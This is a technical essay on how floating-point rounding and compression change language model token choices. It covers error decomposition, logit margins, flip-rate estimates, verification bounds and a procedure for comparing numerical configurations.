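A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the vector from the previous layer with stored information about earlier tokens (the key-value cache) and outputs a new vector. Zhu and colleagues divide the error in a layer's output into three parts.

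Let H be the exact input vector and C the exact cache, and let H′ and C′ be the versions the computer actually has. Let F be the layer in exact arithmetic and G the same layer in low precision, including the rounding of its result. Then

G(H′, C′) − F(H, C) =
[G(H′, C′) − F(H′, C′)] + [F(H′, C′) − F(H′, C)] + [F(H′, C) − F(H, C)].

The first bracket is the new error from this layer's arithmetic, the second is the error inherited from cached tokens, and the third is the error from earlier layers. The equation is exact because the middle terms cancel.

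A toy layer computes H + 0.3C, where H comes from earlier layers and C is a cached value, and stores the result to one decimal place. The exact values are H = 2.0 and C = 4.0, so the correct output is 3.2. The computer has H = 2.1 and C = 4.1, which give 3.33, and it stores 3.3. The new error, from rounding, is −0.03. The cached error is 0.3 × 0.1 = +0.03, and the error from earlier layers is +0.10. The new and cached errors cancel, so the total error is +0.10.

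In Qwen3-14B running in BF16, the total squared error grew exponentially through the layers, and some layers contributed much more than others. Correcting only the worst one or two layers would not be enough, because Zhu and colleagues found that even 1% of the final squared error (10% of the unsquared error) was above the level at which answers began to flip often.

Their estimates for individual layers are less certain than the equation, because they come from fitting straight lines to noisy measurements and assuming that errors from different layers mostly do not interact. When they looked for layers that could do without extra precision in the attention step, leaving it out of the earliest layers worked better in all five models than leaving it out of the layers with the lowest estimated contributions.

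### Most digits disappear between kernels

Zhu and colleagues examined the machine instructions of the main kernels on an A100 and found that a model running in BF16 does much of its arithmetic in FP32. In matrix multiplication, 93% to 97.6% of the floating-point instructions take BF16 inputs but add up the products in FP32. Other steps, such as normalization, convert their inputs to FP32 before computing. Most of the precision loss occurs at the end of a kernel, when it reduces its FP32 result to 16 bits before writing it to memory for the next kernel.

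To test this, the researchers ran each operation in three ways: entirely in FP32, in normal BF16, and with inputs and outputs rounded to BF16 but all the arithmetic between them done in FP32. They estimated the share of the error due to arithmetic as (E − T + L) / 2E, where E is the mean squared error of the normal BF16 version, T is that of the third version, and L is the mean squared difference between the two. Over 1,024 token positions, this share was negligible for almost every kind of kernel.

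Attention was the exception because its kernel combines several steps and truncates some intermediate results, and the unexpected use of TF32 adds further error.

In a second test, Zhu and colleagues ran the whole model in FP32 but cut the values passed between kernels to between 3 and 22 fraction bits. Fewer answers changed as they kept more bits, and the answers were almost completely stable with well under the full 23 bits.

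They conclude from this that different results on different machines are "strictly a kernel boundary problem", which is too strong. Rounding the same FP32 number to BF16 gives the same result every time, so something must first make the two runs differ. A change in the order of addition can do that, and rounding can then enlarge the difference. Suppose two orders of addition give 18.062498 and 18.062502. The nearest BF16 values are 18.0 and 18.125, and the halfway point is 18.0625, so the two sums round to values 0.125 apart, about 30,000 times their original difference. The Thinking Machines result and the result for HEAL, Zhu and colleagues' repair method, can therefore both be right, because the batch size triggers the difference and 16-bit storage amplifies it.

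### Does the decisive error arise in the body or at the end?

The two research groups disagree about which part of the network matters most. Du and colleagues argue that the final projection, the multiplication that turns the last vector into logits, matters more than all the layers before it. Zhu and colleagues find that most layers need higher precision.

Du and colleagues' main evidence comes from 100 maths problems with TinyLlama. The distance between the BF16 and FP16 vectors at the last layer averaged 1.02 at steps where the texts diverged and 1.14 at comparison steps where they did not. The part of the error that could change the gap between the two leading logits was also nearly the same size in both groups (0.025 and 0.026). The average margin, however, was 0.039 at the diverging steps and 5.73 at the comparison steps.

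They also estimated the ratio of body error to final-projection error as Lα/√d, where L is the number of layers, d is the number of entries in the vector, and α is the size of each layer's change to the vector relative to the size of the vector itself. For TinyLlama, this gives 22 × 0.05 / √2048, or about 0.024, so the final projection would account for almost 98% of the error. They present this as a rough estimate that depends on several assumptions, not as a bound.

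The studies differ in several ways that could affect the answer:

| | Du and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, mainly TinyLlama | 8 to 32 billion parameters |
| Hardware | Mainly NVIDIA A10G | NVIDIA A100 and H100, AMD MI300X |
| What varied | BF16 against FP16 | Several formats against FP32 |
| Where they measured error | In the body and the logits | Just before the final projection |
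| What counted as a change | Any difference in the text | A different final answer |

Some of the conflict is only apparent. If the body error is about the same at every step, it can't be used to predict which steps will flip, but it can still cause the flips where margins are small. Du and colleagues' comparison shows that the margin determines which steps are vulnerable, which is consistent with body error causing the flips at those steps.

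Another of their experiments suggests that error in the body matters a good deal. They ran TinyLlama in BF16, replaced one internal vector with its FP16 counterpart, and checked whether the model now made the FP16 choice. In 34 cases where the two formats had disagreed, replacing a vector in one of the earlier layers produced the FP16 choice about 36% of the time. Replacing the output of the last layer did so 65% of the time, and replacing the vector just before the final projection did so 71% of the time. The projection itself still ran in BF16, so if its own error had been nearly all that mattered, replacing its input should rarely have changed the choice.

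A rough calculation supports this. Rounding a number to BF16 changes it by a root mean square of about 0.15%, while Du and colleagues measured a difference of 0.50% between the BF16 and FP16 logits. If the final projection adds in FP32 and rounds once at the end, that final rounding explains only about 9% of the squared difference, or (0.15/0.50)². Most of the rest must come from the incoming vector or the differently rounded weights.

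But the final rounding can decide the closest choices. In TinyLlama, the top two BF16 logits were tied in 30 of the 59 texts that diverged. Recomputing the final projection in FP32 at steps with very small margins raised the share of identical texts from 41% to 63%.

It matters less in other cases. The same repair brought no gain for TinyLlama at a batch size of 8 or for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and only one percentage point when all of TinyLlama's linear layers ran in FP8, an 8-bit format. For Qwen2.5-3B, the repair gained 3 points on an A10G, 14 on an A100 and 20 on an L4, so its importance depends on the kernels as well as the model. Zhu and colleagues' results do not settle how important it is either, because they measure error only before the final projection.

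A direct test would run the same models in four versions, with the body and the final projection each in either BF16 or FP32. It would keep the weights and preceding text the same and count how often each version's choice differs from the all-FP32 choice. Running only the final projection in FP32 should remove most of these differences if the projection causes most of the error, but few if the body does. The test should include TinyLlama and at least one of the larger models, at batch sizes of 1 and 8. It should also swap the caches separately, because 25 of Du and colleagues' 59 divergences disappeared when they recomputed the step without the caches built up by each format.

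My reading of the existing evidence would change with such a test, but for now an engineer has good reason to measure both sources.

### From measured errors to proven bounds

All these figures describe inputs that someone has tried. A different input could produce a larger error, and only a proof can rule that out.

For a single sum, such a proof is easy. Nicholas Higham's textbook *Accuracy and Stability of Numerical Algorithms* (2002) gives a standard bound. If a computer adds up n products and each operation has a relative rounding error of at most u, the error in the total is at most

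nu / (1 − nu) × S,

where S is the sum of the absolute values of the products and nu must be less than 1. The bound holds for every order of addition, so it covers every batch size and every way of splitting the sum, provided that the hardware keeps to the assumed error per operation.

In FP32, u is 2⁻²⁴, so the fraction is about 0.00012 for the 2,048 products behind one TinyLlama logit. If S is 100, the error in the sum is at most about 0.012. By the 2*e* rule, a margin above 0.024 is safe from errors in this sum, so the expense system's margin of 0.10 passes. If the additions ran in BF16, with u = 2⁻⁸, nu would be 8 and the formula would give no bound.

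The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that all the rounding errors have the same sign. Du and colleagues estimate that the total error typically grows with the square root of the number of terms, about 45 here, rather than with the full count of 2,048. However, the bound ignores any error already in the incoming vector.

Interval analysis can include errors in the input. It replaces each number with a range that must contain the exact value, and every operation produces a new range, rounded outward. If the score for "approve" must lie between 18.01 and 18.09 and the score for "reject" between 17.91 and 17.99, "approve" certainly has the higher score. If the ranges are 17.99 to 18.11 and 17.89 to 18.01, they overlap, and the analysis can't establish which score is higher.

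Plain interval arithmetic often fails to account for errors that cancel. If x lies between 1 and 2, then x − x is zero, but interval arithmetic subtracts the two ranges and gives −1 to 1. The same problem arises when subtracting two logits calculated from the same vector. Subtracting their weights first and then multiplying by the vector gives a tighter bound on the difference. Even so, the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer. If they doubled in each of 40 layers, they would be about a trillion times as wide by the end.

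### When rounding changes the branch a program takes

A bound on the error in a score does not by itself show whether that error changes the choice. The expense assistant, for example, refers a claim to a person when the fraud score reaches 0.80. If the exact score is 0.7999999 but the computed one is 0.8000001, this tiny error makes the program take a different branch than it would in exact arithmetic. Researchers call this an unstable test. An error analysis that assumes both calculations follow the same branch will miss it, and the resulting error can be as large as the difference between the two branches' results. Argmax is a series of tests that can be unstable in this way, since it compares each score with the best one so far.

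Titolo, Muñoz and colleagues (2018), in *Eliminating Unstable Tests in Floating-Point Programs*, developed a way to rewrite programs so that they detect when rounding error could change a branch. The method first finds a bound on the rounding error in each tested quantity. The rewritten program takes a branch only if the quantity is far enough from the threshold that exact arithmetic would lead to the same branch. Otherwise it returns a warning. For the fraud score, a bound of 0.000001 would produce a warning between 0.799999 and 0.800001. The researchers proved the transformation correct and applied it to NASA code that checks whether a drone is inside a permitted area. Some warnings will be false alarms, because the bound is usually larger than the actual error.

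A program can also respond to doubt by computing more digits. Jonathan Shewchuk (1997), in *Adaptive Precision Floating-Point Arithmetic and Fast Robust Geometric Predicates*, did this for basic questions in geometry, such as whether a point C lies to the left or right of a line from A to B. The answer depends only on the sign of

(a₁ − c₁)(b₂ − c₂) − (a₂ − c₂)(b₁ − c₁),

where the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the horizontal and vertical coordinates. The program first calculates this in ordinary arithmetic, along with a bound on the error. If the result is farther from zero than the bound, its sign must be correct and the program stops. If not, the program calculates the result more precisely, reusing its earlier work, and continues to exact arithmetic if necessary. Most cases stop at the cheap first step.

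Computing a margin is a similar problem, since only its sign determines which of two options wins. Du and colleagues' repair likewise recomputes the final projection in FP32 only when the margin is small. It comes with no guarantee, because the recomputation still starts from a vector with BF16 errors in it and the researchers set the threshold by experiment. A full guarantee would also be harder than in geometry. Shewchuk's formula uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication, which a computer can carry out exactly. Language models also use exponentials and square roots, whose results generally have infinitely many digits. If two exact scores were equal, computing more digits might never show that they were equal.

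### Proofs about neural networks

Neural network verifiers are programs that try to prove statements such as "no change of less than 1% in the brightness of each pixel will change this image's label". Many of them treat the network as a function on real numbers, but the program that runs the network uses floating-point numbers, so a very small proven margin may disappear in practice. The verifier's own calculations may also contain rounding errors.

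Kai Jia and Martin Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can make neural network verifiers wrong in practice. They adjusted the brightness of an image until a verifier could only just prove that its label was safe. Then they searched the supposedly safe range and found images that the running network labelled differently. They also built networks that made another kind of verifier give wrong results. They concluded that a verifier must model the floating-point calculation exactly or allow enough room for its errors.

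Even careful interval arithmetic with outward rounding can produce a range that misses the deployed program's output. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes between a range that contains the exact output and one that contains every output the deployed program could produce. A verifier that evaluates the earlier sum as 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gets a narrow range around 0.1, which contains the exact answer, but a program that evaluates it as (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 returns 0, far outside that range. Szász et al. built networks whose behavior depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and these networks misled every verifier they tested.

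One remedy is to require a proven margin larger than any rounding error the deployed program could produce, whatever order it adds numbers in. Another is to verify the program's code, including each floating-point operation. Manino and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight software verifiers on 912 problems written in C, with networks of up to about 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools solved 11% correctly and gave wrong answers on about 3%.

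Even TinyLlama has more than 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest of those networks, so the code-level proofs are far from covering a whole language model. A bound on the final projection is still practical, because it involves one sum per token, but it doesn't account for errors in the vector from the earlier layers.

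## Measuring margins to predict how many choices will change

No proof yet covers a whole language model, so an engineer has to estimate how many of its choices a numerical change will flip. To do this, the engineer runs the model on sample text and measures how far the change moves the margins and how many margins are small enough for a shift of that size to flip the choice.

### Collecting the margins

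The sample should resemble the text the system handles in use, because margins vary a lot between kinds of text. The engineer feeds each text to the model under teacher forcing, so the model scores the next token at every position without adding any tokens of its own. A program saves the few highest logits at each position and computes the margin. A text of 1,000 tokens gives about 1,000 margins in one pass.

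The engineer then repeats the pass under the other numerical configuration. Every position has the same preceding tokens in both runs, so any change in its margin comes from the arithmetic.

Logit margins are measured in nats. At a margin of 1 nat, the leading token is about 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up, and at 0.1 nat, about 10% more likely. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) reports margins at 32,640 positions of Wikipedia text, using the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B in FP16. The last column below gives the density of margins in each range, which is the range's share of margins divided by its width.

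| Margin (nats) | Positions | Share | Share per nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 1,405 | 4.3% | 0.86 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 1,158 | 3.5% | 0.71 |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | 3,139 | 9.6% | 0.64 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 4,682 | 14.3% | 0.57 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 6,720 | 20.6% | 0.41 |
| 1 to 2 | 7,370 | 22.6% | 0.23 |
| 2 or more | 8,166 | 25.0% | |

When the researchers ran the same texts in a larger batch, 62 choices flipped, all with margins below 0.05. Much larger margins at the other 95.7% of positions would not have changed that count.

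The average margin is a poor guide to how many choices will change, because that number depends on the density of margins close to zero. Suppose one system has margins spread evenly between 0 and 6 nats, and another has margins spread evenly between 2 and 4. Both average 3 nats. If a new GPU moves every margin by 0.05 nat, some choices in the first system will flip, but none in the second can.

### Why the output layer has to run in FP32

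Logits stored in BF16 are too coarse to show that density. They usually lie on a grid with steps of 0.0625 to 0.25, so a margin is either exactly zero or at least one step. The small margins that account for most flips therefore appear as many exact ties, with no values between zero and the first step.

Felicio found exact ties at 0.15% to 6.21% of greedy steps, depending on the model and the text. She estimated the density of margins at zero by extrapolating from the share just above zero. With BF16 logits, 50 of 54 combinations of model and text gave a negative density, which is impossible. For Gemma-3-4B, the estimate was −0.012 per nat in BF16 and 0.097 after she recomputed the logits with an FP32 output layer.

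The recomputation converts the last internal vector and the output weights to FP32, multiplies them, and stores the logits in FP32, while the rest of the model stays in BF16. This removes the final rounding to BF16 but keeps the errors already in the vector, which the engineer wants to measure.

A deployed system that stores BF16 logits will still have exact ties. The engineer should count these separately, especially when the numerical change is tiny, because ties accounted for most of the flips under the smallest changes in Felicio's data.

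### From margins to a flip rate

Suppose the density of margins near zero is 0.04 per nat, and a software update moves each margin by 0.05 nat. Only positions with a margin below 0.05 nat can flip, and they make up 0.04 × 0.05, or 0.2%, of all positions. The update will widen the margin at about half of these, so it should flip about 0.1% of choices, or one per 1,000 tokens.

The general version allows changes of different sizes. Let ρ(g) be the density of margins at g, and let Δg be the change in a margin. A choice flips when Δg is below −g, so

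flip rate = ∫ ρ(g) × P(Δg < −g) dg,

where g runs from zero upward. If the changes are small, only margins near zero contribute, and we can replace ρ(g) with ρ(0). The integral that remains is the average narrowing, with every widening counted as zero. When margins narrow and widen equally often and by equal amounts, this is half the average absolute change, E|Δg|. The result is Felicio's estimate:

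flip rate ≈ ρ(0) × E|Δg| / 2.

Doubling the density or the average change doubles the estimate. Du and colleagues argue that the chance of a flip depends mainly on the distribution of margins and much less on the accumulated error. That is reasonable when comparing positions within one run, where they found the error to be about the same everywhere, but it does not hold when comparing a coarse number format with a fine one.

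The derivation assumes that changes narrow margins as often as they widen them. Felicio's alterations came close to this, narrowing between 48.8% and 52.3% of the small margins in 90% of cases. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) offers similar evidence from diffusion language models, which fill in several positions of a text at once. Quantization flipped about half of the choices with a margin below 0.1 (47% in one model and 51% in another).

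*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) is a counterexample to the assumption that margins don't shift overall. It rounded the weights of a model that picks from a set of options in a single pass. The typical drop in the margin, estimated from a fitted line, was 0.02 with 8-bit weights and 1.23 with 3-bit weights. Part of that drop arises because the study compared the original leader with whichever rival scored highest after rounding, and the best of several disturbed rivals probably has a higher score than before. Still, a drop of 1.23 is far too large for a formula that makes that assumption. In such a case, an engineer can fit the line on half the sample and use it to predict flips in the other half. In this study, the predictions were accurate to within 1.3 percentage points at every bit width.

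The prediction also assumes that the size of the change does not depend on the margin. But Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical change was 26% smaller in the tenth of positions where the model was least certain than in the tenth where it was most certain. An average over all positions would therefore overstate the changes at near-ties. Felicio reduces this problem by averaging only over positions with margins below 1 nat.

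The density also has to stay roughly constant over the range of the changes. In the table above, it falls by about half between the first row and the range from 0.5 to 1 nat. The density at zero is a reasonable approximation for changes of 0.05 nat, but it will overpredict flips when changes approach 1 nat.

The formula counts only swaps between the top two tokens, so it misses flips to any other token. Top-two swaps made up a median of 87% of flips under Felicio's mild and moderate alterations.

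Despite these simplifications, the median ratio of the measured flip rate to the estimate was between 0.93 and 1.09, depending on the kind of text. Some of this accuracy comes from offsetting errors, since the falling density makes the estimate too high and the missing third tokens make it too low.

The estimate does worse on Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's data. They report that margin changes had standard deviations of 0.0105 in FP16 and 0.0837 in BF16. If the changes followed a bell curve, the mean absolute change would be about 0.8 times those figures. With the average density for margins below 0.1, which is 0.79 per nat, the formula predicts about 110 flips in FP16 and 860 in BF16, compared with the 45 and 320 they observed.

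The formula overshoots partly because about half of the margin changes were exactly zero, so a bell curve overstates their average size. The measured logits were also 16-bit, so a margin of one step that shrinks by one step becomes a tie instead of a reversal. The formula is about right that flips increase in proportion to the size of the changes, since changes eight times as large produced 7.1 times as many flips.

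### How compression changes choices

Most of the evidence for the estimate comes from compressed models, whose scores change far more than rounding alone would change them. Felicio made 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. She altered them in nine ways:

- rounding the weights to between 3 and 8 bits
- quantizing the weights with GPTQ or with AWQ, two methods that use sample text to limit the damage
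- pruning, which sets some weights to zero, by removing the smallest weights or by using the methods SparseGPT or Wanda
- quantizing the key-value cache
- removing whole layers
- adding random noise to the weights

Each copy scored the same text as its original. The five text collections were maths problems, exam questions, a mixture of the two with the exam questions translated into Portuguese, model-written continuations of Wikipedia passages, and Wikipedia itself. Many of the 802 copies share a model and a text collection, so Felicio treats the 54 combinations of model and text as the independent units. She simulated the compression in the main study and tested real low-precision kernels later.

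Compressing a model to 4 bits can change about a tenth of its choices. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) compressed Qwen3-32B to NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format. The leading token changed at 8.3% of positions in maths text, 10.7% in web text and 12.7% in Wikipedia text.

In mixture-of-experts models, some of the flips begin in the router. Felicio measured the gap between the last expert kept and the first one dropped in two such models. The median gap was 0.047 to 0.078 nats, and 62% to 79% of routing choices had a gap below 0.1 nats. When she forced the compressed copies to use the original routes, 7–15% of the token flips disappeared at 4 bits and 48–66% at 8 bits. The share is probably higher at 8 bits because the other errors are much smaller there, while the routers still have many near-ties. The routers ran in BF16, so some of these flips may have come from exact ties.

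The same analysis applies to reward models, which score whole answers so that developers can pick the better of two. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, compressed eight reward models to 4 bits and compared their choices before and after on 2,985 pairs of answers. Between 1.1% and 12.3% of choices changed, often with little effect on accuracy. In one model, 119 choices changed but accuracy fell only from 88.41% to 88.38%, because 60 choices became wrong and 59 became right.

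Margins help explain why compression changed more choices in small reward models. Shewale and colleagues counted the choices whose margin was less than twice the standard deviation of the changes that compression caused. These made up 24.9% of choices in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 7.0% in one with 8 billion. Under the same compression method, the flip rate was 6.8% in the smaller model and 1.2% in the larger one.

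The researchers also predicted flips with a variant of the estimate that uses every measured margin instead of the density at zero, and assumes that the changes follow a bell curve. This variant overestimated the number of flips in all 30 tests of reward models, usually by 20% to 45%. For language models used as judges, it underestimated the number in two of six tests. In the worst case, it predicted a flip rate of 23.6%, but the observed rate was 37.6%, because choices flipped at margins of three to five standard deviations, where a bell curve predicts almost no flips. An engineer who has measured the changes can avoid this problem by using the measured distribution instead of a bell curve.

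These flip rates don't measure damage. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B that had nearly the same flip rate on maths problems. Pruning the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, while pruning with the Wanda method raised it by 4.8 points.

### Reading total variation and KL divergence as flips

Reports on compressed models seldom give flip rates, and usually give the KL divergence between the original and compressed models' token probabilities, averaged over positions. Felicio found that total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) is much easier to convert into a flip rate. The flip rate divided by the average total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.02 therefore means that about 2% of choices changed.

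The share of choices that change is the square root of the KL divergence multiplied by a factor that ranged from 0.13 to 0.565 across models and texts. A KL divergence of 0.01 could therefore mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of choices change.

A small example shows where the square root comes from. If two tokens are equally likely and their scores move apart by 0.1 nat, their probabilities become about 52.5% and 47.5%. The total variation is then 0.025 and the KL divergence is 0.00125. Moving the scores apart by 0.2 nat instead doubles the total variation to 0.05 but quadruples the KL divergence to 0.005. The expected number of flips, like total variation, grows in proportion to the change in the margin, and therefore to the square root of the KL divergence.

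The factor varies because reports average KL divergence over positions before anyone takes the square root. Suppose one text has a KL divergence of 0.01 at each of 100 positions, and another has 0.25 at four positions and zero at the other 96. Both average 0.01, which has a square root of 0.1. If we instead take the square root at each position and then average, we get 0.1 for the first text and 0.02 for the second. The second text should therefore have about a fifth as many flips, although its reported KL divergence is the same.

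Maths solutions resemble the second text, because most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. Uncertainty is spread more evenly in ordinary prose. Felicio divided the average of the roots by the root of the average and got a median ratio of 0.38 for maths problems and 0.75 for Wikipedia text. Total variation involves no root, so averaging it does not cause this problem.

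A case with only two competing tokens shows why the ratio of flips to total variation should be near one. Suppose the leader has probability p. A small change d in the margin moves p by p(1 − p) × d, which is also the total variation. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a tie and shrinks toward zero as the margin grows. Its integral over all margins from zero upward is one half. If the density of margins is constant, the average total variation is therefore ρ(0) × E|Δg| / 2, which is the same as the estimated flip rate.

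Real text departs from this in two ways that roughly cancel. Large margins are rarer than a constant density would imply, which lowers total variation, but the probabilities of other tokens also change, which raises it. These effects don't have to cancel. For example, if every choice were split 50.5% to 49.5%, moving one percentage point from the leader to the runner-up would flip every choice, even though the total variation would be only 0.01.

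Felicio also tested how well these measures rank compressed models. She took pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and checked how often the copy with more flips had the lower divergence. Across different models and texts, this happened in 10.8% of pairs for KL divergence and 1.3% for total variation. With the same model and text, the figures were 0.2% and 0.0%, so KL divergence is adequate for ranking compression methods in that setting.

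Even then, KL divergence exaggerates the size of an improvement. Some versions of Gemma-3 had extra training to prepare them for 4-bit weights. This cut their KL divergence to 29–57% of its level under ordinary compression, but cut their flip rate only to 55–77% of its level. Counting flips directly is better for anyone who can run both models, since it takes no more computation than measuring either divergence.

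### Where the conversion fails on code

Felicio wrote down predictions before testing eight of the models on a new kind of text, Python solutions to programming tasks. The prediction for total variation held for all eight, with ratios between 0.98 and 1.05. Her method for predicting the KL factor missed by more than 15% for five.

She had also predicted that every kind of alteration would stay within 5.5% of a shared curve relating KL divergence to flips. The prediction failed in all eight models, and one alteration was off by 43%. The test was very strict, since only 38% of the original combinations of model and text would have passed it. But the typical deviation on code was also about three times as large as before. Pruning half of the weights with SparseGPT or Wanda spread the changes more evenly over the tokens than the other compression methods did, so the KL curve underestimated how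 many flips pruning caused.

Total variation also had problems on code when Felicio tested three new models. For Mistral-Nemo, the median ratio of flip rate to total variation fell to 0.91, so using total variation as the flip rate would overestimate flips by about 10%. The ratio stayed between 0.89 and 1.29 for 37 of 38 models that used real low-precision kernels or came from published compressed versions. The exception was an 8-bit version of Mistral-Nemo, which had a ratio of 0.85, again on code.

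She then used the ratio from one kind of text to predict flips on another. The median errors for the three models ranged from 9.5% to 15.6% with total variation and from 34% to 53% with KL divergence. The FP8 format remains untested because 10 of its 12 runs produced invalid numbers.

### Why random matrices produced no flips

Yashwanth's matrix multiplications look like evidence against this kind of estimate, because a formula that assumes independent errors predicted flips and none occurred.

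Exact ties probably account for most of that prediction. At a margin of zero, the formula gives a flip probability of one half, however small the errors are. The predicted rate was eight times as high in BF16 as in FP16, which matches the ratio of their step sizes, but the measured errors were only 2.2 times as large in BF16.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the matrices and inputs contained standard normal random numbers. The highest of the 1,024 scores would usually be around 70, where BF16 values are 0.5 apart (0.25 just below 64). In about 3% of trials, the top two scores would round to the same number. Half of that is 1.5%, close to the predicted 1.36%. The same calculation for FP16 gives 0.19%, close to the predicted 0.17%.

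In a tie like this, argmax returns the same option both times if neither stored score changes. To break the tie, a score has to move by at least a full step of 0.25. Such moves must have been very rare, because the typical error in BF16 was only 0.00117.

Felicio's formula predicts far fewer flips, about one in 10,000 trials. With the same random numbers, the density of margins at zero is about 0.14 per unit of score. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the average change in the margin is at most about 0.0017. Observing no flips is consistent with this estimate, but the experiment is too small to test it properly. It also gives little reason to think that correlated errors prevented the flips.

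### Does disagreement level off near 40%?

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, hypothesizes from two measurements that the share of changed tokens levels off near 40%, whatever the source of the error. Storing the key-value cache of Qwen3-14B in FP8 changed about 40% of its tokens, and compressing Qwen3-32B to 4 bits with AWQ changed 137 of 320, or 42.8%. Verma proposes a test of the hypothesis, but it has not yet been run.

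Verma says that the margins are typically 1 to 3 nats in maths and code. Under the proposed explanation, once the errors reach that size, each contested choice becomes roughly a coin toss, so the number of choices that change depends on how many are contested.

This can hold only over a limited range. Larger errors can reverse larger margins, and they also let more tokens outscore the original choice. With only two options, disagreement would level off at about half, but a language model chooses from its whole vocabulary, so it would almost never pick the original token if errors completely swamped the scores. Felicio measured flip rates of 94% to 100% in copies with 2-bit weights, so 40% is not a general upper limit.

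According to Verma's description, both engines score the same generated text, and the checking code printed in the book works the same way. Differences after the first flip therefore did not inflate the 40% figure, as they would have if each run had written its own text.

But the reported divergences are hard to reconcile with that description. Verma gives average KL divergences of 7.61 nats for the FP8 cache and 6.86 for AWQ. When Felicio rounded weights to 4 bits, the median was 0.108 and the highest was 0.75. If the positions where Verma's runs agreed contributed little, the others must have averaged at least 16 nats. At such a position, a token the original model strongly favored would typically have become millions of times less likely. A software fault or an accidental comparison of different texts would explain such numbers more easily than compression alone. The scores for each position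 would settle the question, but the book does not include them.

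## Testing for changed choices and following their effects

An estimated flip rate needs checking against real runs, and it does not measure how a flip affects the rest of the text. An engineer can check the rate and see these effects by running the same prompts under two numerical configurations and comparing the outputs.

### Setting up the test

The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the inputs. Save each prompt as a list of token numbers, after the software has added any system prompt and chat formatting. Use the same weights, length limit and stopping rule throughout, with greedy decoding or a fixed seed.
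2. Choose a base configuration and write all of it down: number format, GPU type, number of GPUs, software versions and batch size.
3. Run every configuration at least twice. If it gives different texts for the same prompt, something uncontrolled is varying, and the engineer has to find it before going on.
4. Change one part of the configuration at a time and compare each variant with the base.
5. For each prompt, find the first token that differs. Record its position and the leading scores in both runs.
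6. Count that token as a flip and count nothing after it, but let both texts run to the end so that their answers can be compared.

The comparison means little without step 3, which is easy to skip. Du and colleagues could attribute the differences they found to the number format because each format produced identical texts on repeated runs.

Step 4 needs a separate run for each kind of GPU, even on a system that has already passed a batch-size test. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that batch-invariant kernels, which give the same result whatever else is in the batch, can still give different results on different GPU designs.

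Step 5 should compare token numbers, because two different token sequences can print as the same text. It should also keep the scores, which often explain the flip. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a BF16 case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The first pair corresponds to a margin of 0.125, which is one step on the BF16 grid, and the second is probably an exact tie.

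Teacher forcing checks every position in a text, whereas letting the model write freely yields at most one flip per text. But teacher forcing usually processes the whole text in one pass, so it may add numbers in a different order than ordinary generation does. Many of the TinyLlama divergences that Du and colleagues found depended on the stored caches, so a one-pass test would probably have missed them. Teacher forcing is good for estimating flip rates with little compute, but free generation is the better check on a deployed system.

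When two texts end with different answers, the first flip may not be the only cause, because the two configurations keep rounding differently after it. To isolate the first flip's effect, the engineer can make two copies of the shared text before it, add one of the two tokens to each, and continue both copies on the same configuration.

### Five measures

| Measure | How to compute it | What it leaves out |
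|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Flips divided by the positions compared, up to and including the first difference in each text | Everything after the flip |
| Exact agreement | Share of prompts for which both runs write identical tokens | Whether the difference matters |
| First divergence | Position of the first differing token | How far the texts drift apart |
| Final-answer agreement | Share of prompts for which both runs reach the same answer | Whether that answer is right |
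| Correctness changes | Share of questions that only one of the two runs gets right | Changes from one wrong answer to another |

The table leaves out accuracy because accuracy can stay the same while many answers change. If b of n questions are right only in the first run and c only in the second, accuracy falls by (b − c)/n, but the fraction of questions that switch between right and wrong is (b + c)/n.

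### Changing the number format

Du and colleagues compared BF16 with FP16 on 100 grade-school maths problems for each of six models. They ran one prompt at a time on one NVIDIA A10G, using greedy decoding and up to 256 tokens per answer.

| Model | Texts that differed |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 49% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 59% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B (mixture of experts) | 66% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82% |
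| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 100% |

TinyLlama's texts differed in 64% of cases on one set of programming tasks and 70% on another. The first difference usually came early, at a median position between 34 and 50 tokens in the models outside the Qwen family.

The 100% figure probably has little to do with near-ties. Du and colleagues report that FP16 produced unstable and sometimes invalid numbers in this model, and 86 of its 100 texts diverged within the first ten tokens. But Yuan and colleagues ran the same model in FP16 with different software and found its output more consistent than in BF16. The problem therefore seems specific to one combination of model, format and software. Without that model, the range is 49% to 82%.

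### Changing the batch size

In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) counted flips per token instead of changed texts. They tested five models (1 to 14 billion parameters) in BF16, ran each request in batches of various sizes, and compared its tokens with those from a batch-invariant run. They counted only positions before the first difference.

Between 0.32% and 1.27% of tokens flipped, depending on the model and the type of problem. For Llama-3.1-8B on competition maths, the rate was 0.48%. These batches contained copies of a single prompt, unlike those on a real server, but batches of mixed prompts gave nearly the same rate, 0.53%.

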